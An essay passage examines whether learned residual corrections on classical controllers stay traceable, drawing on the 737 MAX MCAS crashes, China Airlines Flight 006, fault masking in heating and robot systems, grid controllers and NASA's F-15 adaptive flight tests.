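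More general research on automation suggests that showing people what a system is doing helps them. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that displays designed for transparency led to faster responses to both minor and major upsets. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. Displaying the base command and the correction side by side would therefore probably help operators. It is less clear how much, because Kim, Yoon and Choi (1997), in *A Symptom Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems*, relate the difficulty of diagnosis to a system's size, interactions and dynamics. Even if the correction is small, adding a network makes the controller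 larger and creates new interactions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when operators have to diagnose an automatic correction in seconds. MCAS contained no machine learning, but it added a correction to what was in effect a base controller, the pilots and the ordinary controls. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor reading of this angle was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

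Boeing's original safety analysis gave the limit for each MCAS activation as 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, but by the time the aircraft entered service the limit was 2.5 degrees, out of slightly less than 5 degrees available in the nose-down direction. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots used their trim switches to move the stabiliser back, if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. The stabiliser stays where the last command leaves it, like the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), so limited movements add up. Two activations that the pilots did not reverse could use almost the whole range.

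On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, one of the two angle-of-attack sensors read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, which used only that sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. In March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

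Indonesia's transport safety committee described in its 2019 report how the fault went undiagnosed the day before the Lion Air crash. A different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft, stopped the movements by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser trim, and flew on to their destination. The captain then reported warnings about airspeed, altitude and the feel of the controls, but not the trim problem or the stall warning that had shaken the control column. Mechanics responded reasonably to the symptoms they knew about by flushing the air-data lines and cleaning an electrical connector, and the aircraft went back into service with the faulty sensor.

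Engineers could state exactly when MCAS would act and by how much, and investigators could reconstruct what it had done from the flight recorders. The crews could do neither, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training. Airlines and pilots first learned its name twelve days after the Lion Air crash. This is closest to the opacity that Burrell attributes to secrecy, and a simpler correction would not have reduced it. Technical staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not fully know the details either, and an international panel convened by the agency concluded that it would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had.

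The MCAS accidents therefore suggest that a fault can be hard to isolate even when every part follows simple rules, and they are poor evidence that learned corrections are untraceable. MCAS responded as designed to a false measurement, so neither the correction nor the ordinary controls had failed. The same faulty sensor also set off the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts, so the crews faced several symptoms with one hidden cause. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected activation within three seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this assumption had moved the stabiliser without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the other alerts at the same time.

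The redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the column. The FAA also required pilots to practise with it in a simulator. None of these changes was meant to make the logic of MCAS easier to read.

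## Faults hidden by compensation

The 737 MAX crews faced several alarming symptoms at once, but a controller can also cancel a fault's symptoms, which engineers call masking. Nobody then looks for the fault until the controller can no longer compensate for it. Masking weakens the fourth premise, because people can trace a failure only after they notice that something is wrong.

### A valve that loses a point a week

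Suppose a schedule sets a heating valve from the outdoor temperature. On a freezing day it opens the valve to 50%, which keeps a room at 21 °C. The schedule does not use the room's temperature, so it has no integral action. A network that receives the room temperature can raise or lower the valve opening by up to 10 percentage points, and each point changes the room temperature by 0.2 °C. At first there is no fault and the correction is zero.

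Deposits then build up in the valve. Each week the same opening lets through a little less hot water, as if the valve stood one point lower, and the network adds a point to make up for it. If the weather stays the same, the figures are:

| Week | Correction | Room with the correction | Room without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| 5 | +5 | 21 °C | 20 °C |
| 10 | +10 (the limit) | 21 °C | 19 °C |
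| 15 | +10 | 20 °C | 18 °C |

Occupants who complain when the room falls to 20 °C would complain in week 5 without the correction and in week 15 with it. By week 15 the valve has lost 15 points, and the correction has been at its limit since week 10. In week 1 the correction could have made up for an open door or slightly cooler boiler water, but after week 10 either would cool the room further.

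A tighter limit hides the fault for less time. With 5 points of authority, the room would begin to cool after week 5 instead of week 10.

A correction can hide a bad sensor or a bad base controller in the same way. If the outdoor sensor reads 3 degrees too high and the schedule closes the valve by 2 points per degree, the valve is set 6 points too low. If a technician types 44 into the schedule instead of 50, the error is the same. In both cases the network adds 6 points and the room stays at 21 °C.

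A network can hide a fault completely only if it has some memory or keeps learning. If the room stayed comfortable after the fault, a frozen network that reacts only to present readings would receive the same readings as before and output the same correction, zero. It produces a correction only when there is some error, much as a proportional controller does, so it hides only part of the fault.

### Masking on robot arms

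Johannink and colleagues tested this kind of compensation. To imitate defective hardware or a badly tuned controller, they added random noise to every command their robot arm received, and in some tests gave the noise a constant bias. In simulation, the hand-designed controller did worse as the bias grew, while the combined controller's average score stayed the same. They explained that reinforcement learning "can learn to simply counteract the bias". Training on the physical arm also proceeded without significant problems.

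They present this as an advantage and suggest that the method could deal with drifting sensors in factories. It helps production, but it also means that maintenance staff can't detect a growing bias from the robot's performance. The experiment provides less evidence about faults that develop in service, because the bias was present during training and the network had the chance to learn it. If the bias had first appeared after the network was frozen, the network might have failed visibly. The group also didn't test whether anyone could find the bias in the logs.

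*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* describes a robot arm that combines a predictive controller, a disturbance observer and a learned correction. Kim and colleagues wanted a network to recognise what was disturbing the arm, such as a heavy payload or a vibration, from the last second of data, but masking was an obstacle to training. Researchers train similar networks for legged robots by matching each stretch of data to the observation that follows it, which works because conditions such as slippery ground affect how the robot moves next.

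This training method did not carry over to the arm. The better the predictive controller and the observer cancelled a disturbance, the less it affected the arm's next state, so a network trained this way couldn't tell the disturbances apart. The group instead trained the network with the true settings of each disturbance, which are available only in simulation. A technician diagnosing a real arm would not have them.

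Conventional parts erased these traces. The learned correction cancels some of what they leave behind, so it should erase more. But the commands still contain information about the fault, because a controller has to command something to oppose a disturbance in order to cancel it. In the heating example, the room temperature shows no sign of the fault in week 8, but the correction is +8.

### Bainbridge on camouflaged failures

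Human-factors researchers described masking decades before the term "residual learning" was used. Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes it causes, so that operators see no trend until it is beyond control. She recommended that the automatic equipment also monitor its variables for unusual movement.

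Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously". In lists comparing people with machines, one human strength was that people's performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. She thought designers shouldn't copy this in machines, because a gradual decline is hard to notice.

Telling operators to watch more closely doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can do this without noticing what the numbers are. A technician could log corrections of +7, +8 and +9 in successive weeks and not realize that they are rising.

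Operators who have to take over suddenly also lack a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Someone who takes over from an automatic controller in an emergency has to act on very little information.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what followed from the flight recorder. The aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right because there was more thrust on the left. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, which moved the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It could turn the wheel by at most 22.9 degrees,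 and it could not use the rudder, which pilots normally use to correct for a failed engine.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

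In the 73 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit, the wheel's deflection more than tripled while the bank barely changed. The heading had drifted by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. The crew knew that the engine had failed, but not how much of its authority the autopilot was using to compensate. According to the NTSB, the wheel and the falling airspeed were the only things in the cockpit that showed the situation getting worse. The captain didn't normally check the wheel along with the instruments, and because the autopilot was flying, his hands weren't on the wheel to feel it turn.

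In its training manual, Boeing told pilots to centre the wheel with rudder trim and then disengage the autopilot. The captain, who was concentrating on the airspeed, applied no rudder. He disengaged the autopilot at about 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, when the aircraft was already banked 64 degrees to the right. It rolled over and dived through cloud, and the crew lost track of which way was up. The captain stabilised it at about 9,500 feet. Forces that reached about five times gravity had torn off parts of the tail. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco.

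The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. But it gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Masking explains why the crew had so little early warning, but not why the captain missed the later signs. After the autopilot reached its limit, the attitude indicator showed the aircraft's right bank steepening for most of a minute.

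The FAA has described a similar sequence in general terms. An aircraft can gradually lose control authority without the crew noticing, until the autopilot has none left and automatically disengages. The pilots then suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall.

### What a copilot would have mentioned

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used Flight 006 to argue that the fault lay in missing feedback rather than in automation itself. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The flying would be just as automatic for the captain, but a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably have said so, and the crew would have looked for the reason.

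Norman's other example is a fuel leak that a captain reported in 1987. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was falling although the engines were drawing from another, and went to look at the wing. The captain then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll because one side was about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other. The wheel had been turning slowly in view of all three, but none of them noticed until the falling fuel level led them to look. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer in the simulator also missed the position of the wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident.

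Norman wrote that when the autopilot reached its limit, the crew of Flight 006 didn't have enough time left to find the cause. The NTSB thought the crew had more than enough time, because they lost control more than three minutes after the engine lost thrust, and crews had handled similar failures of the same engine on two recent flights. The two accounts are compatible, since Norman counted from the autopilot's limit and the NTSB from the loss of thrust. An alert when the autopilot had used half of its authority would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least 33 seconds before the limit and 100 seconds before the captain took over.

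Norman thought that any competent programmer could write an alert for a specific case like this, but that nobody knew how to write one to recognise unusual compensation in general. Some aircraft have since gained specific alerts. The pilot's guide to Garmin's G1000 avionics for small Cessnas lists an "Aileron Mistrim" message, which appears when the autopilot's roll motor has to apply a sustained force in one direction.

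### What learning adds to integral action

Neither these aircraft nor the plants that Bainbridge wrote about used machine learning. Any controller that removes errors well will also remove the errors that faults cause. A PI controller that measured the room temperature would open the valve further each week, just as the network does, and it could continue for longer because its integral term can use the valve's whole range. Starting from 50% open, it could hide a loss of one percentage point a week for 50 weeks, compared with 10 for the clipped correction. A learned correction therefore isn't a new kind of hazard, and one with a tight limit may hide a slow fault for less time than the integral action that engineers have accepted for decades.

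But learning can hide faults that integral action leaves visible. Integral action removes steady or slowly changing errors, so if a worn gear shook a robot arm twice a second, a mechanic could still see or hear it. Kim and colleagues trained their corrective network on oscillating torques of up to 2.5 cycles per second, as well as on changes in friction, short knocks and payloads of up to 3 kilograms. Some of these oscillations are too fast for their conventional observer, so the network is meant to cancel them. The group treated the oscillations as disturbances rather than faults, but a failing part can produce the same torques.

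A learned correction can also be harder to interpret. The integral term in a heating loop is a single number, which a technician can compare with its value on a similar day last winter. A network's correction might be +6 on a cold morning, +2 in the afternoon and −1 when the sun is out. If the valve weakens, all three may change by different amounts. To detect that, the technician has to know which conditions the network responds to and compare corrections made under the same conditions. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* describes an extreme case, a controller for simulated walking robots that stores separate corrections for different phases of the stride, each computed from 2,500 random combinations of the robot's measurements.

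When a loop has both integral action and a learned correction, the two can hide a fault by each compensating for part of it. If a valve has lost 10 points, the integral term might supply 4 of them and the network 6, so an alarm that sounds when either one exceeds 7 would stay silent. Engineers would do better to compare the total command with what the same conditions used to require.

### The size of the correction as an alarm

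A learned correction arguably makes faults easier to find. With a base controller that has no integral action, a fault's effect is mixed in with everything else that affects the room, whereas a separate correction turns it into a number that software can record and plot. In the valve example, an alarm set to sound when the average correction reaches 5 points would go off in week 5, when the occupants would have complained if there had been no correction. The room would still be at 21 °C, and because the correction has been rising by a point a week, the technician could work out that about five weeks remain before it reaches its limit.

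*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (February 2026) makes a similar claim for its walking robots. The paper takes a correction that persists as evidence of a systematic mismatch between the base policy and the robot, as opposed to a passing disturbance. It measures the correction's activity over a run by averaging its square:

activity = average of (size of correction)²

Squaring is important because a correction that cancels a vibration swings equally in both directions, so it would average to zero if it weren't squared.

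The design keeps the correction small in a healthy robot. The controller raises the correction's gain only while the running average of the robot's score is clearly below the best it has achieved. Otherwise the gain decays towards zero. In a simulated test with a biased actuator, the correction stayed near zero before the fault, became active after it, and faded once the fault was gone. An alarm triggered by the correction would seldom go off without cause, but it wouldn't go off until the robot's performance had dropped, because only a drop activates the correction.

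The same paper describes a procedure that would silence the alarm without repairing the fault. If a fault persists, the controller's designers train an updated base policy or a fixed add-on to reproduce the correction. They call this consolidation and count it as successful when the correction becomes inactive again, which frees it for the next fault. But the actuator is still faulty, and someone who later sees a correction near zero could conclude the robot is healthy. A technician who raises the heating schedule by 6 points because the network keeps adding 6 does the same thing. Either change should go into the maintenance record as a sign of a possible fault.

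An alarm based on the size of the correction also works only if the correction is normally small. In the oscillator simulations of Félix-Arredondo and colleagues, the correction was on average at least as large as the final command, even without a fault. If the alarm threshold were set above that level, a fault could hardly increase the correction enough to trigger it. Kim and colleagues penalise large corrections during training and teach their network to recognise the undisturbed condition, so their design suits this kind of alarm better.

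People also have to receive the information in a form they can use. In *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, Trujillo and Gregory (2013) tested displays that showed pilots how much of the available safe flight envelope a manoeuvre was using. With the displays, the pilots held altitude less accurately and reported more mental demand, although Trujillo and Gregory suggest that better awareness of the aircraft's state may be worth these drawbacks. This is some reason to prefer an alert at a threshold over a gauge that people have to watch constantly.

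### Checking the plant against a prediction

Fault-detection engineers use a related signal, the prediction error. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault, which makes faults harder to detect in a closed loop. The detectors it tested nevertheless detected and distinguished three successive faults. Each detector received the control signal along with the measurements, so it could compare the plant's actual response to the command with the expected one.

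The same approach reveals a valve fault that the room temperature alone would not show. In week 10 the room is at 21 °C, which looks normal, but the total command is 60%, and a healthy valve at 60% would have warmed the room to 23 °C.

An engineer could also use the estimate from the disturbance observer in Kim and colleagues' arm to monitor the arm's health. The estimate stayed close to zero on a simulated arm that matched the observer's model exactly, but not on the real arm, because the model had the friction and masses wrong. An alarm on a real arm therefore has to compare the estimate with a baseline recorded when the arm was in good condition.

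*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) supports both points mathematically. It shows that the prediction error is sufficient to detect a fault in a closed loop, and that the change a fault causes is equivalent to uncertainty in the plant model. In the heating example, the 2-degree gap could mean that the valve has weakened or that the model always overestimated how much heat the coil delivers.

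Faults that bring the whole loop closer to instability may leave another sign. Many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) argues that this effect should also appear in systems under feedback control, but that the controller's constant influence often makes it hard to predict exactly when the system will become unstable.

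### What the alarm cannot locate

An alarm on used authority can show that the plant, the sensors and the base controller no longer fit together as they did, but not which of them has changed. In the heating example, a weakened valve, an outdoor sensor that reads 3 degrees too high or a typing error in the schedule would each produce a correction of +6 points. Cooler boiler water or a draughty new door could also produce it, without any fault in the controller.

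The correction may even cause the problem that the alarm seems to indicate. If the room sensor starts reading 2 degrees too high, the network removes 10 points to bring the reading back to 21 °C, and the room cools to 19 °C. The alarm sounds, as it should, but the log looks as though a valve were letting through too much water and the network were compensating. A second thermometer would show that the room was at 21 °C until the network intervened.

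Engineers can sometimes locate the fault by disturbing the plant slightly. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) computes test signals for determining which of several models describes a feedback-controlled system while disturbing it as little as possible. In a simulation with five candidate models, whose parameters differed in increments of about half a percent, the test identified the right one after 400 time steps.

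To test the heating valve, a technician could freeze the network's correction, open the valve by another 5 points and wait. If the valve is healthy, the room will warm by 1 degree. If deposits have reduced the effect of each extra point, the room will warm by less. An error in the schedule or the outdoor sensor would not change the 1-degree response. The technician has to freeze the correction first because the network would otherwise cancel the extra heat, as it does other disturbances.

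## Which part acts in the hard cases

The fifth premise is that the base controller governs the hard cases or can take over in them. A technician can freeze the correction on a heating valve and wait, because a room cools slowly, but a pilot whose aircraft has just lost a control surface doesn't have that time, so it matters which part of the controller is steering. Experimenters can test whether the base controller governs by putting the plant in the same difficult situation twice, once with the correction and once without.

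### Three sorts of hard case

A case can be hard because the base controller is weak there, because the conditions are outside the training data, or because the system is so close to a limit that a small push could take it past.

That push can be very small. The unstable plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k), for example, can recover only from errors below 5. At an error of 4.95, the full command of −1 reduces the error to 4.94 and the plant recovers. If a correction weakens the command by 0.02 at every step, or 1% of the actuator's range, the error rises to 4.96, 4.97, 4.99 and then just past 5, where no command can bring it back. The log would show the base controller at full strength and a correction too small to notice on a graph.

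Some situations are hard in all three ways. In Bloor and colleagues' simulated reactor, for example, the fixed gains failed at the most difficult setpoint, which was also outside the network's first round of training and close to the temperature at which heating becomes counterproductive.

Hard cases are a problem for the fifth premise. The correction is needed only when the base controller would fail on its own, and in those cases any success depends on the correction, which is the part people can't explain.

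The dilemma applies most clearly to tasks that either succeed or fail. In many control tasks, results vary by degree, so a correction can be useful without being decisive. Success can also depend on both the classical controller and the learned correction, so the correction can be necessary even if it contributes less than the controller.

### Tilted blocks

Johannink and colleagues tested the hand-designed controller, alone and combined with the learned residual, on the real robot arm that inserts a block between two standing blocks. With the standing blocks straight, each version succeeded in all 20 trials. The group then randomly set each standing block straight or tilted it 20 degrees in either direction. The hand-designed controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the combination in 15.

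The tilt leaves too little room to insert the block directly from above, and the hand-designed controller can't respond to it because only the network receives the blocks' positions. The network learned to nudge the blocks slightly in the right direction without tipping them over, which the group calls very difficult to specify by hand. The hand-designed controller still moved the arm along its general path, and in the group's experiments a network without it learned more slowly and performed worse in the end. But roughly 13 of the 15 successes depended on the network's correction.

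The five failures are also hard to explain by looking at the base controller. It ignores the blocks, so it attempts much the same movement in the trials that succeeded as in those that failed.

The network had been trained on tilted blocks, so the experiment shows what happens when the base controller does badly in a situation that training covered, but not how the correction would handle an unfamiliar one.

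### Fast movements and a shaking mount

The arm in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* completed its paths with either controller, so the results compare their accuracy. The group attached a 500-gram counterweight, applied oscillating torques to the joints, and had the arm trace circles and figure-eights at speeds from about 0.3 to 1.7 times normal. They ran each path ten times with each controller. The correction lowered the average tracking error by 27.8% on the circles and by 16.7% on the figure-eights, where it fell from 27.8 to 23.1 millimetres. The averages varied by about 0.3 millimetres between trials.

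The gap between the controllers widened as the joints moved faster, and it was largest while the arm was speeding up or slowing down. The correction therefore contributed most where the base controller had the most trouble. The limit on the correction grows with the tracking error, so the base controller acts alone when tracking is good and the network gains authority as tracking gets worse. There are good stability reasons for such a limit, but it works against the fifth premise.

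Kim and colleagues also tested a disturbance that training had not included. A crank shook the arm's mount back and forth 150 times a minute, with peak accelerations greater than gravity. The correction reduced the error in the shape of the path by 38%, from 16.1 to 10.0 millimetres.

Shaking the mount was a limited test of unfamiliar conditions because, as the group points out, its effect on the joints lay within the trained range. The shaking produces oscillating torques in the joints, and 150 cycles a minute, or 2.5 per second, is the top of the frequency range used in training. The group leaves tasks with a lot of contact, whose disturbances fall outside the trained range, to future work.

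### A walking robot on uneven ground

*Residual MPC* (October 2025) reports a stronger test outside the training data. Its base is a predictive controller for a humanoid robot weighing about 25 kilograms, and a network adds torques at the leg joints. The formula scales these torques but doesn't clip them. In simulation, the network's correction extended the range of speeds the robot could follow by about 78% forwards, 12% sideways and 9% in turning.

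The network trained only on flat ground. On uneven ground, the predictive controller alone failed almost immediately because it assumed the wrong ground height, but the controller and network together kept walking. Together they also handled step timings the network had not trained on, including ones with both feet off the ground. So a learned correction can still work in unfamiliar conditions.

The paper then compared the torques from the base controller and the learned correction. The correction grew relative to the base torque as the commanded forward speed rose, and again just before a foot was due to land. Around landing, it pushed in almost exactly the opposite direction to the base controller. The base controller plans for heel and toe to land together, but the combined controller put them down separately. Someone who read only the base controller's plan would therefore misunderstand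 the robot's movement at landing, when a badly timed contact could make it fall.

Even so, the base controller strongly influenced how the robot walked. A network trained alone with the same rewards learned to glide by tapping its feet rapidly on the floor, which probably works only in the simulator. With the predictive controller underneath, the robot took distinct steps at the planned rhythm. Its feet sometimes caught on simulated steps, so the group raised the planned foot height from 7.5 to 15 centimetres, and the robot then cleared the simulated steps without retraining. Engineers could still adjust the robot's gait through a readable setting, on ground where the base controller alone would have fallen.

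An engineer who knows what the base controller leaves out can also partly predict where the correction will be large, though not which torques the network will output. For example, the base controller has no rule to stop the robot's knees from colliding, and the correction was larger in the combinations of sideways movement and turning that bring the knees together.

The results on uneven ground come from simulation. On the real robot, the group tested walking forwards, walking sideways and turning, and kept the tests modest to avoid breaking the robot.

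### A tenth of the torque

*Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji, 2026) measures how much of the torque comes from the learned correction in a simulated rehabilitation robot that moves a patient's leg with three cables. The base controller uses equations for the leg's motion to compute the torque at each joint. A neural network adds a correction of at most 5 newton-metres at the hip, 3 at the knee and 2 at the ankle.

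The main test lasts ten seconds. Between the first and fifth seconds, the simulated leg becomes 10% heavier, and its other dynamic properties change with it. From the fifth to the ninth second, random torques disturb the joints. The correction reduced the tracking error by 42%, from 22.1 to 12.8 millimetres. Averaged over the run, the correction's torque was about 12% of the base controller's at the hip, 8% at the knee and 21% at the ankle.

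The base controller's share of the torque stays high partly because it includes everything needed to support the leg and move it along its path, even when nothing is wrong. The change in error over time better shows what the correction did. Averaged over ten versions of the random disturbance, the correction reduced the error by 82% while the leg's properties were altered and by 68% during the disturbance, compared with 24% in the first second and 23% in the last.

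In a separate run with neither the altered leg nor the disturbance, the accumulated error was almost the same with and without the correction. The correction therefore added little when the base controller's equations were right, but most of the accuracy depended on it when they were wrong, which fits both halves of the dilemma fairly well.

### The same correction near a limit

The rehabilitation robot also shows that a correction can do harm while staying within its limit. On a circular path that differed from the training path, the correction again reduced the tracking error, this time by 45%, but the joints went outside their permitted angles more often. The simulation checked each joint every hundredth of a second and recorded 44 violations with the base controller alone and 101 with the correction.

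The network's reward penalised tracking errors and large or rapidly changing corrections, but not joint-limit violations. Part of the circle also ran along the knee's lower limit, so following it more closely probably took the knee past the limit more often. Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji tried reducing the correction whenever the knee came near its limit. In a repeat of the test, this cut violations from 102 to 47, the same number as with the base controller alone, but 37 of those were now at the ankle. The tracking error rose from 12.1 to 17.5 millimetres.

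They also varied the greatest force that each cable could supply, using a separate version of the simulation:

| Greatest force per cable | Error, base controller alone | Error with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 N | 38.6 mm | 74.4 mm |
| 60 N | 22.5 mm | 22.8 mm |
| 70 N | 20.6 mm | 13.4 mm |
| 100 N | 20.6 mm | 13.2 mm |

The correction's torque limit was the same in every row. The correction reduced the error by about a third with strong cables but nearly doubled it with the weakest ones. With 100-newton cables, the correction raised the peak demand on the cables from 66 to 86 newtons, so it needed force that weaker cables couldn't supply. A delay in the cables' response had a similar effect. With 70-newton cables that took about 30 milliseconds to respond, the correction increased the error from 25.5 to 30.5 millimetres.

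An engineer who had tested the robot only with strong cables would have had little warning of this. These results come from simulations with assumed cable strengths, but real actuators also weaken, slow down and reach their limits.

### Grid controllers that wait for an overload

Some power-grid controllers use their learned part only in hard cases. They relieve overloaded lines by changing how lines connect at substations, which reroutes the power. They choose between discrete switching actions instead of adding a correction to a base command, but the question of which part acts when is the same.

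*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes hand-written rules that engineers place around learned grid controllers. One rule, an activation threshold, lets the controller act only when the load on the most heavily loaded line exceeds a set level. Another returns the substations to their standard arrangement once the grid is safe again. The learned controller therefore acts only in the dangerous hours, and the rest of the time the grid relies on the arrangement people chose. If lines came near overload for 20 hours a year, the learned controller would be active about 0.2% of the time, but it would make the choices in all the hours that could lead to a blackout.

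The threshold makes the controller easier to understand because operators know in advance when the learned part can act, though not what it will do. According to the survey, there is "no golden rule" for choosing the threshold. A high threshold leaves the learned part less time to relieve a line before it overloads, while a low one lets it act in more situations that people could have handled with simple rules.

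Readable controllers have trouble in these hours too. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) used rule-based controllers to generate examples for a learned one to imitate. These controllers also do nothing unless there is a current risk, and one of them picks the action that most reduces the heaviest line loading. When a line in the lower-voltage part of the grid was out of service, this controller failed on almost every day for all but three lines. A network that learns only by imitating such a controller has no good examples to copy for those days.

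### NASA's F-15 flights

In 2006, NASA tested a learned correction in flight on a heavily modified F-15. The base controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces, and a PID controller dealt with the remaining error. Three small neural networks adjusted the roll, pitch and yaw commands and kept learning during the flight.

Engineers restricted this learning to hard cases. In a simulator, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres without any failures, recorded the errors, and set the learning threshold at 120% of those errors. In normal flight the errors would stay below it, so the networks' weights would not change. Limits on the size of the weights also kept the correction's control authority small.

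*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) describes tests in which software froze the left stabilator, one of two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With it frozen, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two test pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a standard scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

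The pilots gave ratings of 2 or 3 when nothing was broken. The first pilot to fly with the frozen surface rated two parts of the task 6 and 5. On a later flight with the same failure, that pilot rated both parts 3, and most other ratings with failures were between 2 and 4. The pilots had learned to compensate by moving the stick diagonally to get a pure pitch response, without realising they were doing so.

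Switching on the networks did not consistently improve the ratings. The pilots generally found the pitch response better, but the aircraft now tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's attempts to stop a movement keep it going. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that the diagonal stick movements linked pitch and roll in the data, which could have affected what the networks learned. The base controller, the networks and the pilot were therefore all responding to the failure at once.

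The networks made one aspect of handling worse in the kind of emergency they were meant for, even though their correction was limited and fairly readable. Each network was essentially a weighted sum of its inputs, and engineers could interpret many of the weights as changes to the controller's gains. They recorded the weights and analysed them after the flights. Because the networks were unusually simple, the result is more troubling for the hope of bounded opacity.

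A second set of flights had a better result. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a simulated failure that made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In the most severe version, flown without the networks, a further 7% drop in the strength of the pitch feedback would have made the aircraft unstable. NASA switched the networks on in somewhat milder versions, and they increased the stability margin and brought the aircraft's response closer to the intended one. But their weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so an engineer who measured the stability margin after one manoeuvre couldn't be sure it would be the same after the next.

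NASA continued the work after these flights. Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe the later improvements to the networks in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

### A thousand inverters with one model

A small correction can also matter more when many controllers use it. Suppose a grid has 1,000 solar inverters that each supply up to 0.1 megavars of reactive power, and each inverter's correction is typically wrong by 5% of that maximum, as often too high as too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the typical error for the whole group is about 0.16 megavars out of 100, or 0.16% (5% divided by the square root of 1,000).

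If all the inverters run the same network and make the same mistake together, nothing cancels. The average error is 5%, and the group is wrong by 5 megavars. Most real groups would fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two inverters and n is the number of inverters, then

typical average error = 5% × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

A correlation of 0.1 gives an error of about 1.6%, ten times that of independent inverters. Adding more inverters hardly helps, because it shrinks only the independent part of the error.

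The inverters are most likely to make errors at the same time in conditions their training data didn't cover. On ordinary days, their errors may differ because their local conditions do. But a heatwave that the training data didn't include would affect all of them on the same afternoon. Training a separate network for each inverter wouldn't solve this if none of the training data included heatwaves.

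Controllers on the same line also respond to each other's effects. Suppose each inverter removes 0.3% of the voltage error at each step. A hundred inverters would remove 30%, and the voltage would settle. A thousand would correct by 300%, so the error would change sign and double at every step until the inverters reached their limits. Testing one inverter, or even a hundred, would not reveal this problem.

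Identical droop rules can cause the same trouble without any learning. But engineers can read a droop rule's gain and calculate how many inverters a line can take. With a network, they would have to measure how strongly it responds to voltage under many different conditions. Clipping each inverter's correction does limit the total, but if each correction can move its inverter by 15% of its range, a shared mistake can move the whole group by 15% of its combined range.

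### Rescue without explanation

Defenders of residual control can accept that the correction decides many hard cases and still think the design worthwhile. A correction that succeeds where the base controller would fail is a gain, even if nobody can explain it, and the clip limits the harm it can do. A factory that has to insert blocks would rather have 15 successes than 2. Bosworth mentions an aircraft that crashed in 1984 after a change in wing angle made it too unstable for its conventional controller. Few people would have objected to using a correction with hard-to-read weights if it had prevented the crash.

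This is a good argument for using corrections, but it is about performance. The fifth premise was supposed to let people rely on a controller they understand when it matters most, and a high success rate doesn't provide that.

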